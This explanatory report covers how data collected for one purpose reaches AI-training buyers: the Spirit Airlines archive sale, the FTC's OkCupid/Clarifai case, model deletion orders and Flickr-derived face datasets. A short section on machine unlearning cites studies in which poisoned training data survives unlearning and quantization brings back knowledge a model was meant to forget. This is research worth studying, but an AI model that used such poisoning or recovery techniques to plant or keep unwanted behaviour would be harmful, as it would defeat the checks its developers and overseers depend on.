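# Secondary sale of training datasets: how data collected for one purpose reaches other buyers, and what that does to consent

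## How data collected for one purpose reaches another buyer

An organisation that collects information about people for one purpose can often pass it to someone who wants it for another. Magazines rented out their subscriber lists long before the web. Today the buyer is increasingly a company that wants to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the information. Staff at Spirit Airlines, the American low-cost carrier that stopped flying in May 2026, wrote emails and Microsoft Teams messages to colleagues because their jobs required it. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reported that a federal bankruptcy judge approved the sale of these messages on 17 November 2026, and that Google intends to train AI models on them.

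The attendant is a data subject, a person the data is about, whether or not they supplied it. Much of what an archive contains about someone comes from other people. For example, a supervisor's email about the attendant's sick leave is data about the attendant, who may never have seen it. The holder is the organisation that has the data now and can decide to pass it on. Spirit was the first holder of the messages, and Google also becomes one when it receives them.

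Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one the collector originally stated. It can happen without a transfer, for example if an airline trained its own customer-service chatbot on old staff emails. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) divide the life of information into seven states, from collection through inference and generation to action. They argue that each state changes the questions about where the information came from and what legal basis covers it.

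Secondary sale is a narrower category: the transfer of data, for money or some other benefit, to a party that did not collect it and will use it for its own purposes. An employer that sends its records to a payroll firm is not making a secondary sale, because the firm follows the employer's instructions and serves the employer's purposes. A person who sells their own data is not making one either. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a phone app whose users choose which kinds of activity it records, set the price, and can bar particular companies from buying, controls the flight attendant did not have over Spirit's archive.

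A downstream buyer is any party that obtains the data after the first holder, including those who buy from another buyer and those who pay nothing. Google could have downstream buyers too. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) describes terms under which third parties that buy access from Google would "supposedly" have to keep to the same limits as Google.

### Why the original purpose does not fix the value

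A training dataset is a collection of examples used to adjust the very large set of numbers in a computer program called a model. During training, the model predicts part of an example, such as the next word of an email. The training software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After many millions of these adjustments, the numbers encode the patterns in the examples that helped the model predict. The developer decides what the model has to predict, and whoever collected the examples had no part in that decision and may never have noticed those patterns.

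财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trade, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, and engineers discuss the cause on Slack, the workplace chat service. Someone emails the solution round, and GitHub, where programmers store their code, logs the change that fixed the fault. Everyone involved only wanted the website to work again, but a developer of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can use the four records together as a worked example of how to diagnose a fault. The report adds that working knowledge of this kind is hard to find on the public internet.

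Developers also build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks, which they call reinforcement-learning gyms. Gizmodo connects these gyms to the market for defunct start-ups' emails and chats. Buyers in that market pay for content. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, thinks a Slack archive alone may sell for more than another firm's chats, emails and calendars combined if its conversations are varied and deep enough.

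It is less clear how much real archives improve a model. According to the same summary, no company has released tests that compare training on them with the alternatives, and prices remain uncertain. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reasonably questions whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for succeeding in business. That doubt probably matters less for narrow tasks, such as repairing a login page, which a company can do competently even if its business fails.

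The purpose of collection shapes what a dataset contains. People choose flattering pictures for a dating profile, so a model trained on those profiles learns from few candid photos. But the purpose does not limit what else a developer may extract from the data, and new uses can emerge long after the data is collected. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, quoting Forbes, recounts that when the captioning company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold 13 years of Slack messages, support tickets and emails. Staff wrote the oldest of that material years before a market in AI agents existed, so no collector could have told them about this use at the time.

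### The routes out of the first holder

Data leaves its first holder by six main routes.

- Direct sale or licence: the holder supplies a copy for a fee and, under a licence, sets terms on its use. In June 2026 Google offered some Android developers payment for the code behind their apps, on a "non-exclusive" basis that left the developers owning it, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).
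- A gift to an affiliate or investee: the dating site OkCupid gave users' photographs to Clarifai, an image-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested.
- Resale by a broker: a firm that deals in data buys it and sells it on, or finds a buyer on the holder's behalf. The cielo24 archive went this way, through SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down.
- Public release for research: Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, published a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos in 2014, and IBM later built a dataset of faces from part of it.
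- Purchase of the whole company: in June 2026 the start-up Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would buy it, and a buyer of a company gains control of the company's records along with everything else.
- Sale of assets in bankruptcy: Google won the auction for Spirit's data with a bid of $10 million, as Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* reported.

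Because data can be copied, the provider keeps a copy in most of these transfers. A developer who licenses code to Google, for instance, can license it again next month. An archive can also go through several kinds of transfer in turn, such as from a failing start-up to a broker, then to a firm that builds training environments for AI ("gyms"), and then to an AI laboratory. The data subject may have dealt only with the start-up.

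Companies that are not in financial trouble can sell their data too. Newsroom America, summarising reporting by WIRED, says brokers have been writing to companies to propose selling their documents, emails, Slack messages and support tickets to AI laboratories. The pitches WIRED reviewed offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. ITPro quotes a data dealer who licenses working companies' operational records to laboratories and regards the Spirit deal as "that same process applied to a bankruptcy estate".

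The routes by which data reaches another buyer differ a good deal for data subjects, mostly in who else finds out. A bankruptcy sale needs a judge's approval and leaves public filings. CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* records that members and staff of the flight attendants' union came across the plan to auction Spirit's messages in one of those filings. Two companies that agree a private licence may have no duty to publish anything. A gift can be even harder to trace, since it produces no invoice. Public release is visible to everyone, but the holder immediately loses practical control because anyone may download a copy, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies.

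### Buying a company and buying its data

Eight days after Warmly announced the HubSpot purchase, Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, received an email from Mercor, which supplies data to AI laboratories. Mercor offered up to $300,000 to buy or license only Warmly's internal records (Slack chats, code history, project files and transcripts of staff meetings). Greenwald turned down the offer and several similar ones, according to 财联社.

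Buying a company's shares and buying its data differ legally in who holds the data afterwards. A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. When a buyer acquires the shares, the company still holds the data and keeps the same contracts, debts and promises to its users and staff, although the buyer now controls its decisions. When a buyer acquires the data itself, a different legal person becomes a holder, and the old promises do not automatically follow. The sale contract and general law restrain the new holder, but the data subjects are normally not parties to the contract and may have no way to enforce it.

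Some deals fall between the two. In a merger, the acquired company may dissolve into the buyer, which then takes over its obligations by operation of law. A buyer may also purchase a running business's brand, customer accounts and database without buying the company itself. A different company then holds the users' data, though they may notice only a new name at the foot of an email.

Users get only limited protection when a company changes owners but continues to hold their data. The new owner can have the company rewrite its policy for data it collects in future, put old records to new uses so far as the law allows, or copy the database to the parent company. That copying is a further transfer and raises every question a direct sale would. Still, these users have a continuing service, with an account they can close and an address for complaints. Spirit's customers don't, because Spirit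 no longer runs an airline.

### Privacy policies and the business-transfer clause

In a privacy policy, an organisation publishes what personal data it collects, how it uses the data and with whom it shares it. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, so much of a policy's force there comes from a rule against deception, under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, can act against a company that breaks its promises. The wording therefore matters a great deal. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots, where few rules directly govern how a company may exploit what users confide, so users' protection depends more on the company's promises.

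Nearly every such policy includes a business-transfer clause, which lets a company pass personal data to a new owner in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. In its privacy statement, the genetic-testing company 23andMe said that if it was involved in a bankruptcy, merger, acquisition, reorganisation or sale of assets, "your Personal Information may be accessed, sold or transferred as ...". The company also promised that the same privacy statement would apply to the data after it was transferred to the new entity.

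Such a clause is broader than it may appear. A database is an asset, and a "sale of assets" does not require that the business survive. A seller will prefer to read the clause as covering a sale of the database alone, although one could argue that data moves "as part of" a transaction only when it accompanies something larger, such as the service that collected it. The clause does not identify the buyer or limit the buyer's line of business. The promise that the old privacy statement will continue to apply gives some protection, but less than it appears to, because companies commonly reserve the right to amend their privacy policies. Some companies offer a little more. Google, for example, says in its policy that it will notify affected users before their personal information is transferred to a new owner or becomes subject to a different policy.

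Lawyers include a business-transfer clause because leaving it out has led to legal trouble. The online toy shop Toysmart had promised customers that it would never share their details with a third party. When it failed in 2000 and put its customer list up for sale, the FTC sued. Congress changed bankruptcy law in 2005. A bankrupt company whose policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders may now sell that data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a court approves it after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. A business-transfer clause helps a seller argue that the sale is consistent with the policy. The clause costs nothing to add, so a company that hopes to be bought has good reason to add it early.

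The clause does not fully cover employees. Companies write privacy policies mainly for customers and website visitors, while staff messages usually come under employment contracts and rules on the use of work accounts. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, observe that the agreement between Spirit and Google addressed consumers' privacy but did not mention the privacy of employees, whose messages made up much of the data on offer.

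### Consent, notice and legal permission

People arguing about these transfers often confuse consent, notice and legal permission. Consent is a person's agreement to a use of their data, which implies that they could have refused. Notice means the data holder has told people what it does or plans to do with the data. Legal permission means the law allows the use, whether or not anyone agreed to it or heard about it.

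A business-transfer clause on a website gives general notice to those who read it. Companies tend to treat continued use of the service, or a ticked box, as consent too, but people dispute whether anyone can meaningfully agree to a sale to an unknown buyer. Some notices are also less likely than others to reach the people affected. The union says the auction plan was "buried" in Spirit's bankruptcy papers, where a lawyer following the case would find it but a former flight attendant looking for work probably would not.

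The judge in the Spirit case found that the procedures for de-identifying the data (removing or altering details so that records can no longer readily be tied to a person) complied with the applicable data-protection laws. This finding concerned legal permission and did not depend on each worker's consent. European law distinguishes permission from consent more explicitly. It lists six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, and consent is only one of them.

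An employee's agreement to the sale of their emails does not guarantee that the sale is allowed. Someone at a medical company might be happy for an AI developer to have an old email thread, but if the thread discusses a patient's diagnosis, the employee's consent does not cover the patient, and medical-privacy law may forbid the sale regardless.

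## OkCupid's dating photos and a facial-recognition company

OkCupid's users did not agree to the transfer of their photos to Clarifai, and nobody told them about it. No general American privacy statute forbade the transfer. The FTC instead based its case against OkCupid on what the company had written in its own privacy policy.

### The request and the handover

Clarifai approached OkCupid in September 2014, when its chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of users' photos, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. The chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, wrote that OkCupid must have a "HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents reported by Reuters and cited in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

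The two companies did no business with each other. Zeiler could ask for the data because all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Match, which runs about 45 dating services, had bought OkCupid in 2011, but some of the founders had stayed. One was president of Humor Rainbow, the company that operates OkCupid, and another had become chief executive of Match Group, LLC. Humor Rainbow's president and chief technology officer both helped arrange the transfer. Clarifai received nearly three million photos, along with the users' demographic and location information.

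That extra information probably made the photos more useful, because a developer can compare the age and sex a model predicts from a face with those listed in the dating profile.

OkCupid signed no agreement with Clarifai and set no conditions on how Clarifai could use the data. Clarifai paid nothing for it, so Privacy Guides' *OkCupid Settles After Selling 3 Million Photos to a Facial Recognition Company* (2026) is imprecise in calling this selling. If anyone on OkCupid's side stood to gain, it was the founders, whose shares in Clarifai would be worth more if its products improved.

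Under its policy at the time, OkCupid could share personal information with service providers, business partners, companies in the same corporate family, and authorities with a legal demand such as a subpoena. For anyone else, OkCupid promised to tell users first and give them a chance to opt out. Clarifai did no work for OkCupid, so it was not a service provider. It was not part of Match's family of companies either, since OkCupid's founders had invested in it as individuals. No court or agency had demanded the photos, and OkCupid never offered users an opt-out.

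"Business partner" is the vaguest of these categories and might have given OkCupid a defence. But OkCupid later insisted publicly that it had never had a commercial agreement with Clarifai, which made that defence hard to use. A one-page collaboration agreement in 2014 could have made the FTC's case much harder without changing anything for the people in the photos.

### The press report and the investigation

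The transfer became public almost five years later, in July 2019, when The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* described dozens of face databases that companies and researchers had compiled without people's knowledge. Zeiler told the newspaper that Clarifai had built one of them from OkCupid images and used it to develop a service that identifies the age, sex and race of a face. He also said that Clarifai would sell its facial recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police departments under the right circumstances. An OkCupid spokeswoman said that Clarifai had approached the site in 2014 "about collaborating" and that no commercial agreement had followed. She did not say whether Clarifai had obtained the photos without OkCupid's consent.

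The FTC alleges that this reply was part of a long effort to conceal what had happened, in which executives at Match and OkCupid drafted a statement that obscured the facts. When users asked, OkCupid told them any suggestion that it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

By the end of July 2019, Match had finished an internal investigation and written to Clarifai, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Match Grp* (2023). Match demanded that Clarifai destroy any profile images it had copied and any works derived from them. It also told Clarifai to stop accessing Match's services and to stop trying to create profiles there, which reads as though Clarifai had taken the photos without permission.

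According to the same ruling, the FTC sent OkCupid a demand for information in an unrelated investigation in November 2014, two months after the alleged handover. OkCupid answered that it had shared users' personal information with outsiders only in aggregated or anonymised form. The FTC closed that investigation in 2015. Match's explanation is that the evidence showed users knew their profiles were public and that others could use them. This has some merit, because people post dating photos for strangers to look at. But a stranger browsing the site sees a few profiles at a time, whereas Clarifai received millions of photos with other data attached. The policy was also a promise about what OkCupid itself would hand over.

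After the newspaper report, the FTC opened a new investigation, and in March 2020 it issued a civil investigative demand, a kind of administrative subpoena. Match produced some documents and withheld others, citing attorney-client privilege and the protection for lawyers' preparations for litigation. In May 2022 the FTC asked a federal court to make Match hand over 136 of the withheld documents. The National Law Review's *Could there be Trouble in Paradise for Match Group, Inc.?* (2022) quotes the agency's complaint in the petition that Match was withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication". Match tried to have the case sealed and, as Biometric Update reported, to litigate under a pseudonym. In May 2023 the court refused to keep most of the record sealed, and the FTC eventually won enforcement of its demand.

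Jordan Stein, whose photos were on OkCupid, sued Clarifai under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the case in 2021 because Clarifai did too little business in the state, with two customers and seven cents of revenue there, according to The National Law Review. So the court never decided whether Clarifai had needed her consent. Stein sued again in Delaware in March 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022).

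The FTC announced its settlement on 30 March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Humor Rainbow and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, disclose or delete personal information, or what their privacy controls do. They must keep records and notify the FTC of relevant corporate changes for ten years, and the order expires after twenty. They neither admit nor deny the allegations, and they pay nothing. The order does not require them to tell the users whose photos went to Clarifai, or require anyone to delete anything.

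### Why the promise mattered

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone suffered a measurable loss. The complaint against OkCupid has a single count, most of which compares the company's privacy policy with its handover of user data.

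If OkCupid had told users in 2014 that it might share their photos with companies developing image-recognition software, the same handover would have been consistent with its policy. The FTC could still have challenged the later denials, but it would have lost the main basis for the count. Zeiler described nearly the same situation to The New York Times. He had signed a deal with a large social media company to train face-recognition models on its images, and he said the company's terms of service permitted it. That company's users may have known no more about the deal than OkCupid's users knew about the handover.

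The FTC could instead argue that such a transfer violates Section 5's ban on unfair practices. It would need to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. The injury to someone whose face helped a model estimate ages is hard to quantify, so this would usually be the weaker case.

A company has to reserve the right to share data before collecting it, because it can't safely add that right to its policy afterwards. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to pass on customers' information, then rented it to marketers and changed its policy to allow this. The FTC acted against the company in 2004.

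ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* advises companies to ensure their disclosures cover all sharing with third parties, including AI platforms, and to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are certain to stay true. This is sound advice for a client, but it also means a company can lower its legal risk by promising users less, as well as by sharing less of their data.

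The same theory explains why the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users that it could break. This is a better explanation than The Next Web's, which is that Clarifai received the data through a request and did not initiate the transfer. The transfer began with that request.

### Why there was no fine

The FTC cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5 alone. It can seek fines when a company violates an existing order, or when the conduct also breaks certain rules or statutes that carry penalties set by Congress. No such statute covered the dating photos. By contrast, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), filed in its other case against Match, relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a statute about online subscriptions that does carry penalties.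 Match settled that case for $14 million in August 2025, as Inside Privacy reported.

The FTC also could not easily make OkCupid or Match give up any profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency cannot use Section 13(b), the provision it used here, to obtain refunds or make companies surrender their gains. Section 13(b) is also worded to cover a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and in 2019 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC case against a drug company whose conduct had ended years earlier. The FTC could point to OkCupid's more recent denials, but a trial over a 2014 handover would have been risky.

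Under the settlement, future violations could bring monetary penalties, according to MLex's *OkCupid settles with US FTC over claims it shares users’ data* (2026).

All this is a reasonable defence of the missing fine, but a less convincing one of the order's other omissions. The Next Web, citing lawyers at Venable, notes that many earlier FTC privacy orders required companies to run a compliance programme or notify people, and this one requires neither. The FTC could have negotiated for either, or for the deletion of the photos, despite the limits on fines.

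### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has previously required companies to delete models as well as data. In a model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, a regulator or court requires a company to destroy models trained on wrongly obtained data. The reasoning is that a company that deletes the photos but keeps the model still has most of what it wanted from them.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, is the closest precedent. It had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public face datasets and used the result to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, it had to delete three kinds of material:

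- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- face embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program uses to represent a face, if the user had not expressly agreed to their creation
- any models or algorithms that it had developed, even in part, with Ever users' photos or videos.

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models, and then had to confirm to the FTC that it had done so, in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The regulator normally relies on a company's word in this way, with the threat of prosecution or fines if the statement is false, and does not inspect the company's servers.

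In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app that had collected data from children without proper parental consent. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. It also paid $1.5 million, because the children's privacy law allows fines for a first violation.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged many innocent customers. A settlement in December 2023 required Rite Aid to delete the images and anything developed from them, and also to direct third parties to do the same.

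The OkCupid order requires none of this. This may be partly because OkCupid did not have Clarifai's models and Clarifai was not a party to the case. The FTC could have required Match to demand deletion, as it required Rite Aid to do, but Match had already sent such a demand in 2019 and, without a contract, had little means of enforcing it.

Clarifai deleted the photo data anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to a document that Reuters saw and PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) described. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also destroyed any models it had trained on the photos and had passed the data to nobody else. As reported, it made the statement about the models to the congressional office, not to the FTC. Trahan called the confirmation "a step in the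 right direction" but said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place."

### What deletion can reach after twelve years

Deleting the dating photos from 2014 still has some value for the people in them. Hackers can no longer steal them from Clarifai, and Clarifai can no longer train another model on them.

It is harder to judge how much deleting the models mattered. Face-analysis software becomes outdated quickly, and a service that Clarifai had already built by 2019 was probably worth little by 2026, so deleting the models may have cost the company almost nothing. Clarifai did not say how long the models had been in use.

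The OkCupid photos could also have influenced newer models. Developers often start a new model from the numbers in an old one instead of from random values. They may also have an old model label new photos, then train a new model on those labels. In the second case, the new model has never processed an OkCupid photo, so a company could say in good faith that it was not trained on the OkCupid data. That argument would be harder to make under the Everalbum order, which covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' data, but someone would still have to decide how many steps removed from the data a model must be to fall outside the order.

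Another gap is that deleting a model at Clarifai does not delete any copy a customer runs on its own computers. Clarifai said it had not shared the photos, but that doesn't rule out customers having copies of the models. The Next Web reports that it is still unknown whether the models survive elsewhere through licences or derived models.

A company that deletes data also keeps what it gained in the meantime, including revenue, customers and investment that an early product helped attract. When Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, settled, it said its newest face-recognition model, released in September 2020, used no Ever users' data. It could comply with the order and stay in the business that those users' photos had helped it enter. An order against Clarifai in 2015 would have come when the photos mattered most to it, but OkCupid was then telling the FTC that it had not shared any such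 data.

### Removing data without destroying the model

Destroying a whole model is a blunt remedy, particularly if the disputed photos were a small part of its training data. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the result is a model that could have come from training without those examples.

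This is difficult because of the way training works. Each step follows a rule of roughly this form:

new numbers = old numbers − (step size × gradient)

The gradient is the direction in which the model's error on the current photo grows fastest. It depends on both the photo and the old numbers, which were shaped by every earlier photo. Without one photo from early in training, every later step would have come out slightly differently, so even a developer with a complete log cannot simply subtract that photo's contribution. There is also no particular group of numbers that stores only one person's face.

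Developers who plan ahead can remove a photo's influence from a model exactly. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a smaller model on each and combining their answers. To remove a photo, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The method can reduce accuracy somewhat, and it saves little retraining if the unwanted data is scattered through every part. A company that had kept all of its OkCupid photos in one part could drop that part's model and keep the others.

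Most other methods are approximate. The developer trains the finished model a little more, so that it does worse on the unwanted examples while staying accurate on the rest. Pawelczyk, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained image classifiers and language models on data that included examples doctored to cause measurable effects, then used each method to remove those examples. The methods failed to remove the effects across several kinds of doctoring, even with a fairly large computing budget. This is a demanding test, since ordinary dating photos are not designed to affect a model in this way. But it shows that a model can pass the usual checks of whether data has been removed and still be influenced by that data.

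A model can also regain knowledge it was made to unlearn. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took language models that had supposedly unlearned certain texts and rounded the models' numbers to a coarser scale, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after it. Those methods had changed the numbers so little that rounding often undid the change.

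Retraining without the disputed data remains the most reliable way to remove its influence and still keep a model. To do this, the developer must know which examples went into each model, including any older model used as a starting point or to label photos. OkCupid had set no terms requiring Clarifai to keep records of this.

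## Flickr photographs in face-recognition datasets

OkCupid broke a promise to its users, but it is harder to say who broke one to Flickr photographers, many of whom had publicly given strangers permission to copy their pictures. Dominique Allman Papa of Evanston, Illinois, joined the photo-sharing site in 2005, uploaded pictures of her children and largely forgot about her account. The New York Times reported in *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019) that, fourteen years later, the children's faces were in a database that companies around the world used to test and train face recognition.

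### Yahoo's collection

Flickr opened in 2004 and encouraged its members to use Creative Commons licences, standard licences that let anyone copy a work on certain conditions. The versions on Flickr require credit to the photographer, who can also forbid commercial use, forbid altered versions, or require that altered versions carry the same licence. By 2010 members had put these licences on more than 100 million images, according to *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021), part of an artist's project that traces where face datasets go.

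Yahoo released its Flickr collection, called YFCC100M, in late June 2014. It contained 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, *YFCC100M*, 2015). The photos came from 578,268 Flickr users (*Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, 2015). The original download was a 12.5-gigabyte file that contained links to the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. It also listed each picture's uploader, title, tags and camera, and gave the location of about 48 million photos.

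People from Yahoo, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (an American nuclear-weapons laboratory) and In-Q-Tel (the CIA's investment arm) helped create the collection. They wanted it to serve many kinds of research and named face recognition as one. They called it "free and legal to use", but only 31.8% of the items had licences that allowed commercial use.

Yahoo did not notify the photographers. David Ayman Shamma, who helped create the collection, told The New York Times that his team had distributed links so that a member who deleted a photo or made it private would also remove it from the dataset. This safeguard could work only until someone downloaded the photo. The newspaper also found a security flaw that let outsiders open some photos after their owners had made them private.

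### MegaFace and its users

In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington used Yahoo's collection to build MegaFace. Earlier tests of face recognition had become too easy, so the researchers wanted to see whether a program could still find the right person among a million strangers. To include enough different people, they took photos from many accounts and assumed that two faces in the same photo belonged to two people (*The MegaFace Benchmark*, 2015).

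They later added a training set of about 4.7 million faces of 672,000 people, grouped by person, with an average of about seven faces each. A developer can use these groups to train a model to produce similar lists of numbers for two photos of the same person and different lists for photos of different people. The model can then compare faces that were not in the training set.

Anyone downloading the set had to accept seven terms published on the University of Washington's download page. The terms limited use to non-commercial research and education, bound the employer of any researcher who worked for a company, and made the researcher responsible for defending the university against legal claims. They contained nothing about the people in the photos. When The New York Times asked for access in 2019, the university granted it within a minute.

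More than 100 organisations took part in the university's MegaFace contest, including Google, the Chinese companies Tencent and SenseTime, and the Russian company NtechLab. Records of download requests, which a reporter obtained from the university, also list the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, In-Q-Tel and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Harvey found requests from Europol, the Turkish police and Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police.

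A request for the data does not show how the requester used it. SenseTime said its researchers used MegaFace only for academic purposes. NtechLab said it deleted the data after the contest and had never trained the main version of its algorithm on it. Even if both statements are true, the companies could have gained commercially without training their products on the data, because face-recognition vendors advertised their MegaFace scores.

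Harvey checked the photographers' licences for the 3.3 million photos behind MegaFace and found that 69% prohibited commercial use and all required credit. He says no photographer was credited. The university did label each photo with the number of the Flickr account it came from, which a spokesman described as a way of honouring the licences. Readers can't tell from that number who took the picture, but reporters used the numbers to trace many of the photographers and, through them, the children.

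Other researchers made further datasets out of MegaFace:

- MegaAge (2017), with funding from SenseTime, for estimating people's ages
- TinyFace (2018), for recognising faces in low-resolution images such as those from security cameras
- DiveFace (2019), with more than 120,000 images of 24,000 people, sorted by gender and into three broad ethnic groups.

DiveFace's creators wanted to make face recognition less biased, and in *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) they acknowledged the limits of dividing people into three groups. Still, a child's photo from a family album could now be in a third-generation dataset with an ethnic label that nobody in the family had chosen.

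The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, giving the end of the contest as a reason.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM built the dataset it released in January 2019 from Yahoo's collection. According to *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), IBM's software checked that each link still worked and that the photo had a Creative Commons licence, then downloaded the photo and looked for faces. It discarded faces that were too small or turned too far from the camera, which left about one million.

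IBM then measured those faces in ten ways. The software located points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and calculated distances and ratios between them. Other measures covered symmetry, skin colour, and the age and gender a model predicted. These measurements later mattered in court, because Illinois regulates scans of a face but exempts ordinary photographs.

In Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used test set from 2007, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin, so a system could do well on it and still often fail on women with darker skin. The IBM researchers were trying to fix this problem and wanted better measures of how varied a dataset's faces were, beyond age, gender and skin colour.

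### The case for open release

Thomee and colleagues argued that public datasets give researchers "data equality". In 2014 an engineer at Facebook could experiment on a huge private collection of photos, and nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment. Teams that test their programs on the same public images can compare results, and other researchers can check them.

This is a good argument for a shared test, but the links that Yahoo used as a safeguard partly undermine it, because later researchers receive a different collection as members delete photos. MegaFace avoided this by distributing copies, so deleting a photo from Flickr didn't remove it from the dataset. A dataset's creators have to accept less reproducibility or give the people in it less control.

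The argument from bias is also stronger for testing than for training. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has only 1,270 photos, all of members of parliament from six countries. Researchers used it to show that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. A sample of politicians is poor for some purposes because it includes no children, but researchers can recruit a more varied group with consent. Sony AI did so for a benchmark it published in 2025, which has about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people. The company paid the participants and allowed them to withdraw.

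Training an accurate face-recognition system takes many faces, and asking each person for permission would cost much more than using their photographs without asking. Some would probably refuse, since a person can reasonably object to helping surveillance systems recognise everyone equally well.

### What a copyright licence leaves out

Copyright in a photo normally belongs to the photographer, so a Creative Commons licence gives the photographer's permission for others to copy it under certain conditions. It cannot give the consent of the person in the picture, who may not know that the photo exists. Creative Commons warns that privacy and publicity rights may limit what people can do with a licensed work.

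The New York Times found a 15-year-old in Las Vegas whose toddler photos were in MegaFace because his uncle had posted them after a family reunion. Nick Alt, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, was angry that researchers had used his photos of children at a public event for machine learning. He had chosen Flickr partly because he could prohibit commercial use. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Illinois, was untroubled and said people should expect others to scrape what they post publicly. When the reporter asked about the people in his photos, he said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

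These licences are also irrevocable, so a photographer who changes their mind and switches a photo to "all rights reserved" cannot impose the new terms on someone who already has a copy under the old ones. The licence conditions matter only where the user needs the copyright owner's permission, and American companies often argue that they don't need it because training a model is fair use.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

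In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the Princeton researchers Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happened after dataset creators tried to withdraw data. Their cases show the same chain of copies and derivatives, though they did not come from Flickr.

DukeMTMC was made from camera footage of people walking around Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million images of people it classed as celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. Both creators withdrew their datasets in April 2019, after Harvey and journalists criticised how they had gathered the images and who was using them. A third dataset, LFW, was never withdrawn.

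Peng and colleagues listed the derivatives of each dataset, including trained models, then used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited the originals or the main derivatives. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. For each dataset they sampled 20% of the papers or 400, whichever was fewer, spread across the years of publication. One of them read all 946 sampled papers to see which had used the data and in what form.

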